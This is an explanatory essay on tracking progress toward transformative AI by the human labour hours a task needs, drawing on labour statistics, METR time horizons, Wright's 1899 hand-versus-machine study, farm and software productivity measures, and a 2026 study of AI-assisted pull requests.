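# Measuring progress toward transformative AI by the human hours that tasks take

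## Why count the hours a task takes

One way to measure progress in AI is to pick a defined piece of work and record each year how many hours of human labour it takes as AI systems take over parts of it. The measure matters to anyone who wants early notice of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used that term in his 2021 essay *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* for AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He mainly meant systems that could automate essentially every human activity needed to speed up science and technology.

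The proposal to count hours came up in a short exchange among readers under the essay. One reader asked what timeline of AI capabilities people could use to track progress, observing that a list of eliminated jobs would be strange and sometimes ill-defined because AI tends to take over part of a job at a time and firms then reorganise around it. Another reader thought job displacement was still worth following, even where only part of a job goes. People have discussed displacement by machines for centuries, and the measure assumes only that a machine reduces the need for human labour, not that it solves a problem the way a person does. A commenter agreed in reply, but worried that coarse figures such as the unemployment rate, or the average productivity of labour against capital, could miss AI progress if AI made workers more productive. The commenter suggested choosing specific tasks, such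 as making a pencil, and measuring how many hours of human labour each took this year, but acknowledged that this would be hard for a category as diverse as new software, which has no standard unit to count.

Like displacement, the number of human hours needed to make a pencil can measure progress regardless of how the machine works. The hours fall whether the machine imitates a craftsman or does something no craftsman ever did.

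A forecaster can estimate when world population will reach 10 billion by extending an existing trend, but Karnofsky's essay points out that transformative AI has no comparable trend. He hoped to find an underlying quantity that changes regularly, and compared the situation to heating water. At 150° Fahrenheit (66° Celsius), someone watching for bubbles would see no progress, but a thermometer would show that the water had warmed from 70° and was on its way to 212°. Similarly, in early 2020, Covid case counts were growing exponentially before hospitals filled with patients. This kind of forecast requires both a current temperature and a boiling point, and hours per task could at best supply the equivalent of the temperature.

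Karnofsky considered a more obvious measure, how "impressive" AI systems are, but did not trust it. AI has not progressed the way a student does, from a fourth-grade science exam to a fifth-grade one and eventually to a doctorate. Computers played superhuman chess in the 1990s, long before they could reliably tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Karnofsky had also often seen one AI researcher call a result huge and another call it minor, and he concluded that experts would fiercely dispute any definition of the vertical axis. He mentioned that AI might instead first do whatever a person can do in one second, then whatever takes ten seconds, but thought this progression could be confusing too. Counting hours does not settle which tasks deserve attention, but it narrows the argument, because people who disagree about AI can still measure the same number of hours once they agree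 on a task and on what a finished result looks like.

Transformative AI is defined more vaguely than the measure of progress toward it. Another reader of the essay complained that nobody could settle a bet on the year transformative AI arrives. One common definition requires an effect at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. The reader replied that ordinary software might already qualify, since the world economy grew almost threefold between about 1760 and 1840 but roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Karnofsky accepted that the term was vague and said he had found no better way to point at something important. This vagueness is a reason to prefer indicators whose meaning does not depend on how transformative AI is defined.

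### What unemployment and productivity record

Unemployment and labour productivity are statistics for a whole economy or sector. Their exact definitions explain much of why AI could fail to show up in them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. It counts them as unemployed if they had no job that week, were available for work and had made at least one active effort to find a job in the past four weeks. (Workers on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled need not have searched.) The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed together.

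If AI cuts a bookkeeper's paid week from 40 hours to 20, the bookkeeper still counts as employed. A bookkeeper who loses the job and stops looking for another leaves the labour force and isn't counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate ends up almost where it was before the job loss.

The unemployment rate can fall even when there is less work on offer. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the rate fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The labour force had shrunk by 178,000 people in a month and by about 1.04 million in a year, IBTimes UK reported in *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. The rate had been 4.5% a year earlier, and The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* attributed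 the fall to the smaller workforce. Economists pointed to retirements and to the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration. Discouraged job-seekers do not obviously explain the fall, because the number of people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job also went down, by 547,000. These figures are not evidence for or against AI progress.

The Los Angeles Times article also describes a firm where AI seems to be changing the work. Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes home cocktail machines, is holding back on hiring because AI applications now do forecasting and find influencers to promote the product. Its founder, Ryan Close, plans no layoffs. Senior executives have fallen from half of his staff to a tenth in five years, and he says AI tools now handle many of the routine tasks that used to fill senior employees' time. This is one employer's account, it gives no figures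 for hours, and the five years began before ChatGPT was released. But a change like this can happen without adding anyone to the unemployment figures.

Unemployment might also rise too late to serve as a warning. Karnofsky argued in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* that people overstate the contrast when they treat mass joblessness from AI as a near-term problem and a world transformed by AI as a distant one. If he is right, a rise in unemployment caused by AI would give little notice of that transformation.

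Labour productivity looks more promising, since it includes hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it as the quantity of goods and services produced (real output) compared with the hours worked to produce them. In US businesses outside farming, it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That difference is hard to attribute to AI, because the faster period began about three years before ChatGPT came out and includes the pandemic. The bureau's explainer, *How is productivity measured?*, notes that labour productivity also moves when inputs other than labour change, so a new conveyor belt can raise output per hour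 just as a new AI system can.

The way agencies collect the numbers adds to the difficulty. According to the measurement chapter of the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), statistical agencies measure productivity with methods largely developed in the mid-twentieth century. Those methods suit manufacturing better than services, and falling response rates are weakening the surveys they rely on.

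### How large savings vanish in the totals

Even perfect employment statistics could stay the same while AI changed how much labour each task takes. Suppose a consultancy needs 10 hours of staff time to write a market report and sells 100 reports a month, so its staff work 1,000 hours. With AI, the same report takes 2 hours, the firm lowers its price, and orders rise fivefold to 500 a month. The staff still work 1,000 hours. Nobody loses or gains a job, so the unemployment rate doesn't change, although the labour in each report has fallen by 80%.

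The staff's total hours are the hours per report multiplied by the number of reports. If orders had only doubled, the staff would work 400 hours and some of them would probably lose their jobs. If orders had risen tenfold, the firm would need 2,000 hours and would be hiring. The AI is equally capable in all three cases, but employment differs because it also depends on how many more reports customers want at the lower price.

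Output per hour at the consultancy ought to rise fivefold, and it will if statisticians count reports. But they often start from revenue and adjust it for price changes. If the consultancy sells five times as many reports at a fifth of the old price, its revenue stays the same. Unless the price index captures the price drop, real output and productivity will look flat.

A saving can also disappear because the task is small. Suppose a task makes up 1% of all the hours worked in an economy, and AI cuts the time it takes by 80%. If output stays the same everywhere, total hours fall by 0.8% (1% × 80%). Even abolishing the task entirely would cut them by only 1%. Output per hour rises by slightly more than 0.8%. Spread over four years, that is about 0.2% a year, which is too small to pick out in a series that has lately been growing by around 2% a year. Yet in the United States, where about 164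 million people work, 0.8% of all hours is the labour of some 1.3 million people, assuming that hours are spread evenly. Timing the task itself would have shown the 80% reduction.

Timing single tasks has its own weakness, because a handful of tasks, unlike an aggregate, doesn't cover everything. A researcher who picks tasks where AI already does well will find large savings. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when what is measured differs systematically from what is left out. Savings on single tasks also don't simply add up, because any step that remains slow can hold back the whole process.

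Even the simple pencil example has difficulties. An investigator must decide whether to count only the hours worked in the pencil factory or also the hours spent felling the tree and building the machines. Hours per pencil could also fall because of a better lathe, so to credit AI with the saving, the investigator must compare the same work with and without AI.

### Three quantities measured in or around hours

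That comparison needs careful terms, because writing about AI and work often confuses quantities that can change independently. A task is a piece of work with a starting point and a result that people can recognise as finished. Size alone does not make a task long. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could work on the problems in parallel. Debugging a complex system can be a long task when each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the last one.

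The labour requirement is the number of hours of human work that go into one unit of a defined result, using the methods of the day, including AI. The answer to the pencil question is a labour requirement. Human-alone time is how long a skilled person needs for a task without AI. Dividing it by the human time the same task takes with AI gives the speed-up, which for the market report is 10 ÷ 2, or 5. Human-alone time can also serve as a scale of difficulty, on which a task that takes an expert eight hours ranks above one that takes ten minutes, but this scale doesn't measure how much labour AI has saved. The autonomous success rate is the share of attempted tasks that an AI finishes acceptably without human intervention, and it doesn't measure hours.

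A small model shows how the three connect. Let *h* be the human-alone time, *p* the autonomous success rate, and *c* the hours a person spends on instructing the AI and checking its result. Assume that the checker catches every failure, and that after a failure the person does the whole job by hand. The average labour requirement is then

*L* = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

If the 10-hour report needs one hour of instructing and checking and the success rate is 50%, the labour requirement *L* is 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 6 hours, and the speed-up is about 1.7. At a success rate of 90%, *L* drops to 2 hours and the speed-up rises to 5. If the success rate is 50% but laborious checking raises *c* to 6 hours, *L* is 11 hours. That is more than the job took without AI, even though the AI still completes half of these ten-hour tasks on its own.

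These quantities are easiest to confuse when a single published figure combines two of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's best-known paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take, without AI, to complete tasks that AI models complete on their own with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours or that anyone has saved two hours. METR finds that AI agents (systems that take many steps with tools to finish a job) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

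One of the paper's main authors explained this in a note published by METR (2026). Some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if the AI needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each rescue will take longer. In the model above, recovering from a failure would then take longer than *h*, because somebody has to untangle the AI's attempt before starting again. To get from a time horizon to a speed-up, according to the note, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, using something like screen recordings or editor logs.

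### O*NET, the usual list of tasks

To go beyond examples like pencils and market reports, researchers need a list of what people do at work. They usually take it from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with full data. It groups their tasks into broader and broader activities, ending with 41 general ones, which let researchers compare very different jobs.

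O*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks. Each entry gives the occupation, a one-sentence description of the task, whether the task is core or supplemental to the job, how many workers in the occupation supplied information, and the entry's date and source. The file has no column for hours, so researchers have to get the time a task takes from outside O*NET.

The database receives quarterly updates, but the National Academies' chapter says that classifying occupations and mapping tasks to them is slow, which is a handicap when technology changes quickly. The chapter lists the measurement of tasks among the important gaps in economic knowledge. It suggests, as an aspiration, a frequent "task report", like the monthly jobs report, to show which tasks people and machines are doing as AI spreads. It describes studying production by task as an old approach, citing Frederick Winslow Taylor's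 time-and-motion studies of the early twentieth century and research on hand and machine labour in late nineteenth-century factories.

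## Labour hours per product on nineteenth-century farms and in factories

In 1894, the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, how machinery had changed what workers could produce. Congress wanted an answer soon because the men who knew the old methods were "fast passing away". Wright's staff spent five years on the report, *Hand and Machine Labor* (1899), which fills almost 1,600 pages and covers 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product, it gives the hours of labour under an old method and a new one. This is the same comparison as in the pencil question, but with steam rather than AI as the main new technology.

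### One product, timed twice

Wright's agents started from a narrowly specified product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced calf shoes. *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) explains that the agents then matched a workshop that made the product by hand with a factory that made it using powered machines. They watched the work or consulted written records, listed every operation in order, and noted the tools, the power source, the workers and the time each worker spent. They also marked which factory operation did the same job as each hand operation, so a reader can compare the two methods step by step. The labels "hand" and "machine" are loose, because hand workers had saws, hammers and knitting needles, and factory workers still did many operations with the same simple tools.

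*Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) uses steel garden rakes to show how the agents arrived at their hours. Six men in a factory made a batch of 300 rakes in 16 operations. In the first, a worker spent an hour cutting the iron for the whole batch to size with water-powered shears. In the last, a man spent ten hours inspecting the rakes and overseeing the establishment. The agents wanted figures for a dozen rakes, a usual quantity in the trade, so they divided the time for each operation by 25. That gave 2 minutes 24 seconds for cutting and 24 minutes for inspecting and overseeing. A factory that made only a dozen rakes would probably have organised the work differently, so the standardised hours are partly hypothetical.

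The work of making shoes changed substantially. The agents compared a shoemaker who made one pair to order with a factory that made 1,500 pairs, and scaled both to 100 pairs. The shoemaker's work had 72 operations, compared with 173 in the factory.

Selecting and sorting the leather took the shoemaker one operation and the factory eight, because the parts of a factory shoe no longer came from a single hide and workers had to match them. The shoemaker then traced the customer's foot and carved a last, the wooden form on which a shoe takes shape. Making the lasts took 54 minutes 24 seconds a pair, or more than 90 hours for 100 pairs. The factory skipped this work because it bought lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs. Factory workers still cut out some parts with scissors and knives, but they trimmed the leather on powered machines. The shoemaker attached the outsole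 and fixed the shank in place in two operations, using two kinds of awl, while the factory did both at once on a heavy sewing machine. The factory also had work that the shoemaker did not, such as firing the steam engine, and 80 of its 173 operations used steam.

### How much time the factories saved

Wright wanted an average over all the products, but wrote that it was "impossible to carry out calculations" through so many branching operations. Historians made little use of the data until computers could handle them. Atack and colleagues digitised both volumes, and in their 2019 article they found that, on average across 610 manufactured products, the machine method took 14% of the labour time of the hand method, a sevenfold saving. They averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which keeps a few products with enormous savings from dominating the result.

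They also counted what became of the operations. Each column in this table adds up to about 100%.

| What happened to the work | Share of hand operations | Share of hand time | Share of machine operations | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 4.4% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Kept as one operation, with or without power | 67.3% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 56.3% |
| Split into several | 13.4% | 19.2% | 14.6% | 17.2% |
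| Several merged into one | 10.8% | 12.1% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Several regrouped into several others | 4.0% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| New | – | – | 33.4% | 15.8% |

A third of the operations in the factories were new, and they took about a sixth of the working time. Some of the new workers tended engines and boilers. Others supervised or inspected, because nobody made the whole product any more and somebody had to check the result. Timing only the operations that were also done by hand would have missed this work. Suppose a product took 100 hours by hand and 14 by machine, with 15.8% of the machine time going to new operations. The old operations alone would take about 11.8 hours, so the saving would look more than eightfold instead of sevenfold. Leaving out the hours people spend checking an AI's work would likewise overstate the time it saves.

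It would be natural to credit the whole saving to steam. Atack and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper, using 4,405 comparisons in which hand and machine work led to the same intermediate result. Machine labour took 17.2% of the hand time on average in these cases, a gain of almost six times. But steam or water power drove only about 55% of the machine operations. The researchers estimated, in simplified form,

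ln(*T*ₘ / *T*ₕ) = *b* + *λ* × *M*

where *T*ₘ and *T*ₕ are the machine and hand times for an operation, *b* is a baseline for the product, and *M* is 1 if the factory used steam or water power for the operation and 0 if not. The estimate of *λ* was −1.037, which means that power cut the time by about 65% beyond the baseline. Since 55.2% of the operations had power, it contributes 1.037 × 0.552, or 0.572, to an average log saving of 1.761. That is about a third. In ordinary multiples, power accounts for a gain of about 1.8 times and everything else for about 3.3 times, and the two multiply to give nearly six.

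Even a third may be too high, since factory owners probably installed machines where they expected to save the most time. To correct for this, an expert in the history of technology, who saw only a list of the verbs used to describe hand work, judged which activities could feasibly have been mechanised by 1900. Cutting and sewing were judged feasible, while overseeing and finishing were not. When the researchers used these judgements to predict which operations had power, the share explained by mechanisation fell to about 24%, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a third.

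Much of the rest may come from dividing the work more finely. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2014), in *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale in Late Nineteenth Century American Manufacturing*, describe a plough that two men made by hand in 11 operations, while a factory used 52 workers and 97 operations to make a similar one. In the 2022 analysis, measures of the division of labour account for about 16% of the average saving. Almost 10% is associated with the age of the hand records, because older hand methods were further behind. These are correlations, and the factors the researchers measured leave about a third of the saving unexplained. If a firm's hours per product fall after it adopts AI, the cause will be just as hard to isolate, because firms often reorganise work and change how much they produce at the same time.

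The factories were also better than average, because Wright's agents looked for the most modern methods and did not pick products or factories at random. To match the gain in the 4,405 comparisons, labour productivity across American manufacturing would have had to grow by about 1.8% a year throughout the nineteenth century, which is a sixfold gain over the hundred years. Atack and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual rate is 1.5% a year, which is a gain of about four and a half times.

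### The labour in 100 bushels of wheat

Wright's agents compared two methods, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast the hours fall. Agriculture has some of the longest records. *Labor hours per unit of production and related factors, by commodity*, a US series compiled by Acquaye, Alston and Pardey, runs from 1800 to 1986 and covers wheat, cotton, milk, eggs and other products. For wheat, it lists hours per acre and hours per 100 bushels separately.

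In 1820, an acre of wheat took 50 to 60 hours of labour, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The farmer worked with a walking plough and a bundle of brush for a harrow, sowed by hand, cut the crop with a sickle and threshed it with a flail. The acre yielded 20 bushels, so 100 bushels took 250 to 300 hours. By 1890, the same quantity took 40 to 50 hours, according to Oppold (2025), in *American Agriculture History Minute*, a farm-radio feature. These rounded estimates imply that labour per bushel fell roughly sixfold in 70 years. In both years 100 bushels needed about five acres, so the whole reduction came from spending fewer hours on each acre.

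Corn figures cover a longer period. Goleta History's *Crop Production Advancements* gives these hours for 100 bushels:

| Decade | Hours of labour | Acres needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 75–90 | 2.5 |
| 1890s | 35–40 | 2.5 |
| 1930s | 15–20 | 2.5 |
| 1970s | just over 3 | 1.125 |
| 1980s | 3 | 1.125 |

The hours needed to produce 100 bushels roughly halved between the 1850s and the 1890s and halved again by the 1930s. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected about 8 hours in the 1970s, more than twice the actual figure. A trend in hours per product can thus be steady for generations before it speeds up. The forecast would have failed partly because yields more than doubled after eighty years with no growth. From the 1850s to the 1980s, hours per acre fell about twelvefold and the acres needed for 100 bushels fell by a factor of 2.2, which together cut the hours per 100 bushels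 by a factor of about 27. Better seed and fertiliser raise yields, so machines account for only part of the labour saving.

The skill behind an hour of work also varies. Farmers today have far more education and skill than those of 1850 or 1900 (Historical Statistics of the United States, 2006), so raw figures for the farm workforce may overstate how far the labour input has fallen. In factories, raw hours probably understate the fall. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, conclude from Wright's data that powered machinery led factories to replace craft workers with less skilled ones. If an hour of a craftsman's time counts for more than an hour of a machine operator's, the factories saved more labour than the hours show.

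### Hours to buy and hours to make

The economist William Nordhaus used a similar-sounding measure in his history of lighting, *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He calculated how long an ordinary worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what an old 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. It took more than five hours with the tallow candles of 1800 and less than half a second with a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992.

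Nordhaus could compare a candle with an electric bulb because he priced the light instead of the lamp. Official price indexes had mostly followed the prices of lamps and fuel, and he estimated that they had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand. Wright's agents could not have made this comparison operation by operation, because almost none of a candle-maker's work corresponds to a step in making a light bulb or running a power station.

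But hours to buy are a price divided by a wage:

hours to buy = price of the product ÷ buyer's hourly wage

The labour a technology replaces should be measured by the hours needed to make a product. The hours someone must work to buy it measure how affordable it is, and they can change even when the labour needed to make it does not. Someone who earns $30 an hour works one minute to buy a 50-cent pencil. If the buyer's wage doubles and the price stays the same, that falls to half a minute, even if nobody in the pencil factory works any faster. The price also includes profits, taxes, rent and the cost of capital, each of which can change without any change in the labour that goes into the product. An AI company that sold its service at a loss would reduce the hours its customers must work to pay for it, but not the hours needed to produce it.

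### The hours outside the pencil factory

Anyone counting the hours it takes to make something must decide where its production begins. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) traces a pencil back to cedar from the American West and graphite from Ceylon, and then to the saws, trucks and rope that the loggers use. Read wanted to show that no single person knows how to make a pencil and that markets coordinate the work without a planner. He did not count any hours, but his chain of suppliers shows how much labour an investigator could leave out.

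A pencil's direct labour is the hours worked in the pencil factory. Its embodied labour also includes the hours that went into the wood, the graphite and the machines. Direct hours can fall because a factory buys something it used to make. In the shoe example, the shoemaker's hours included more than 90 per 100 pairs for carving lasts, while the factory's included none, although workers at another firm had made the lasts it used. Most of that saving was probably real, since each last served for thousands of pairs, but its size can't be determined from the factory's own hours. Wright's agents sometimes traced an important bought-in part back to its maker, but they did not do this for every input.

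Economists count embodied labour with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. For each industry *j*, the total labour in a dollar's worth of output is

*v*ⱼ = *l*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ

Here *l*ⱼ is industry *j*'s own labour hours per dollar of output, *a*ᵢⱼ is how many dollars' worth of industry *i*'s product it uses per dollar of output, and *v*ᵢ is the total labour in a dollar's worth of that product. Sawmills need steel and steelworks need timber, so economists solve the equations for all industries at once. In matrix form the solution is *v* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *A* is the matrix of all the *a*ᵢⱼ and *I* is the identity matrix.

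For example, suppose making 1,000 pencils takes 2 hours of factory labour and $20 worth of wood. Each dollar's worth of wood takes 0.03 hours of labour in the timber industry and 25 cents' worth of fuel, and each dollar's worth of fuel takes 0.02 hours of labour. The wood therefore takes 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.035 hours per dollar, and the pencils take 2 + 20 × 0.035 = 2.7 hours in total.

This method is broader than Wright's but coarser. Input-output tables describe whole industries, so the method gives pencils the average for all the products grouped with them. Counting the labour in imported graphite requires data on the country that mined it. Standard tables also treat a new machine as an investment rather than a current purchase, so an investigator has to add a share of the labour that went into the machine, based on how much it wears out each year. The same question of where to stop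 counting arises when a company hands work to an AI service, because the company's own hours fall while its records leave out the hours of the people who build and run the service.

### What the method needs and what it misses

Wright's method works best when the product stays the same. For 524 of the 672 products, the descriptions of the hand and machine versions were identical, and in the other cases the two versions served the same purpose. Even products with identical descriptions could differ, as when a shoemaker fitted shoes to the customer's feet and a factory made them in standard sizes. The agents knew that many people thought machine-made goods were inferior, and they tried to find products for which this was not true. In the 2022 sample, 63% of the matched operations belonged to products whose machine-made version the agents judged to be better, and 6% to products whose hand-made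 version they judged to be better. These judgements do not affect the recorded hours. The method also misses much of what a new technology makes possible, because a product that nobody had ever made by hand had no workshop to compare with the factory.

The agents also needed operations they could see. An agent could watch a man cut iron and write down when he started and stopped. It is harder to tell when a programmer starts or finishes thinking about a design, and software also lacks a standard unit.

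Finally, the agents could time an old method only while people still used it. As Congress had feared, they found hand production still going on in the 1890s for only about a quarter of the manufactured products. For most of the others they relied on historical records, one of them from 1813, and on average the hand data were about three decades older than the machine data. With AI, human-alone time is easiest to measure while many people still work without it. Once hardly anybody does, an investigator must rely on old records or ask people to go back to a method they no longer practise. In the second case, some of the apparent speed-up may only reflect their lack of practice.

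## Software output, which has no standard unit

Software has no standard unit of output like the bushel of wheat. A bushel was the same quantity in 1820 and 1890, so dividing hours by bushels gave a meaningful trend. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so hardly anyone pays programmers to write the same one twice, and nearly every job produces something new. A figure such as "hours per app" would therefore average products as different as a pocket calculator and a bank's payment system.

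The specification also changes during the work. Customers who see a first version often ask for something different, and the programmers discard some of their code. The *COCOMO Reference Manual*, which documents a long-established method of estimating software costs, accounts for this by multiplying a program's size by (1 + BRAK/100), where BRAK is the percentage of code discarded because requirements changed. Two teams can therefore deliver identical programs after doing different amounts of work.

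The quality of software can also take months to become clear. A program that passes its tests may start losing data six months later. The hours spent repairing it belong to the original job, but companies rarely record them that way. People also commission different software when code takes less time to write. If a small tool takes an afternoon, they will order ones that nobody would have commissioned when they took a month.

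Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) note in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that software development has no consensus measure of productivity.

### Lines, function points and predicted effort

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, but counting them rewards verbose code. A programmer who replaces 500 clumsy lines with 50 clear ones has improved the program, but their output by this measure is negative 450 lines. AI makes this worse because coding agents tend to write verbose code. The count also depends on the programming language. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, when it was written in Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports about 780,000 lines after Bun's creator moved it to Rust. Comments and later additions may explain some of the difference, but the program did essentially the same job.

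Function points avoid this by counting what a program does for its users. Course slides from RIT, an American university, describe the steps. An analyst sorts the program's functions into five categories, rates each as simple, average or complex, and multiplies by a weight. Here is a count for an imaginary tool that a small library uses to lend books, with the standard weights for average complexity:

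| Category | Functions in the tool | Number | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Add a book, record a loan, record a return | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Outputs | Overdue list, monthly report | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Inquiries | Search for a book, look up a member's loans | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Internal files | Books, members | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Files kept by other systems | Student register | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | | | | 57 |

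The analyst then multiplies the total by a number between 0.65 and 1.35 to account for 14 factors, such as how fast the program must run. With a multiplier of 0.95, the tool comes to about 54 function points. If it took 270 hours to build, its labour requirement is 5 hours per function point.

This count depends heavily on the analyst, although it looks like the unit needed for the pencil question. An analyst who rated every function as simple would get 42 points before the adjustment, and one who rated every function as complex would get 84. A good search function and a bad one also get the same number of points. Much of what programmers do adds no points, including fixing bugs, closing security holes and moving a whole program from Zig to Rust.

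COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model developed by Barry Boehm, takes a different approach and predicts labour from size:

*E* = *a* × (KLOC)ᵇ

COCOMO estimates effort in staff-months from the number of lines of code, in thousands, and two coefficients that depend on the kind of project. For a program of 200,000 lines, the University of Waterloo's *Constructive Cost Model* gives 626 staff-months with the coefficients for small, stable projects and 1,133 with those for medium-sized ones. COCOMO counts 152 working hours in a month, according to notes from University College Cork, so these estimates equal roughly 95,000 and 172,000 hours.

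This formula could be used to estimate human-alone time, since its coefficients come from projects that people completed without AI, but it has the same weakness as counting lines. If an AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for a program that does the same thing, then with *b* = 1.12 the estimated human-alone time and the apparent speed-up both rise by a factor of 2.17 (2 to the power 1.12).

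### How the mix of jobs changes the answer

Suppose a company deals with the problem of units by logging bug fixes and new features separately. With AI, the average bug fix takes 1 hour instead of 4, and the average new feature takes 30 hours instead of 40. The company used to do 100 fixes and 10 features a year. Now that features take less time, it does 100 fixes and 40 features.

| Mix of jobs | Hours with the old methods | Hours with AI | Saving |
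|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 100 fixes, 10 features | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| New: 100 fixes, 40 features | 2,000 | 1,300 | 35% |

Both savings are correct. The figure based on the old mix measures how much less labour last year's work would take today, while the figure based on the new mix measures how much more labour this year's work would have taken by the old methods. The second figure can include hours that nobody would have worked, because the company might never have ordered 40 features at 40 hours each.

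Ignoring the two categories would give a much worse answer. The company used to spend 800 hours on 110 jobs, or 7.3 hours per job. It now spends 1,300 hours on 140 jobs, or 9.3 hours per job. Hours per job rose by 28%, even though a job of either kind now takes fewer hours, because features make up more of the work.

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. If bread gets more expensive and televisions get cheaper, the change in the overall price level depends on how much of each people buy. A Laspeyres index uses the old shopping basket, and a Paasche index uses the new one. Many agencies take the geometric mean of the two, called the Fisher index. In the software example, labour falls to 0.50 of its former level with the old weights and 0.65 with the new ones, so the Fisher index is √(0.50 × 0.65), or 0.57, a saving of 43%. This is a reasonable compromise, but anyone tracking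 AI should publish all three figures, because a wide gap between them shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of weights.

Like Wright's comparisons, these indexes cannot handle a kind of job that nobody did before.

### Pull requests at one company

Programmers on a team usually submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of edits that colleagues can review before they join the main code. A pull request has a recognisable end, so it is closer to a task than a line of code is. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

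The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, which developers did at different times, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the rest of the gain came with accumulated use.

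The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lowest estimates were not clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that the strictest methods understate the gain because they attribute a company-wide surge in output in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

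The data also don't include working hours. If hours per developer had stayed the same, 1.46 times as many pull requests would mean 32% less labour per pull request, and the raw factor of 2.09 would mean 52% less. Developers were active on slightly more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, so the true savings would probably be a little smaller.

Engineers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. By April 2026, bug fixes and features made up a larger share of pull requests. The estimated number per developer had risen 2.6-fold for bug fixes and 2.1-fold for features, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The company's records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

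The share of pull requests that any human reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Part of the saving in labour may therefore come from accepting less human scrutiny. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but the reversal rate would not reveal defects that take a year to appear.

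The company was a favourable place to test AI. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and its bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. It also had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

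Counts for the whole industry are harder to interpret. GitHub's *Octoverse* reported in 2025 that developers on its platform had merged 518.7 million pull requests in a year, 29% more than the year before. New developers were joining constantly, so this figure is weak evidence of how much labour each pull request took.

### From code written to software used

Demirer and colleagues tracked output further, through to finished software. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

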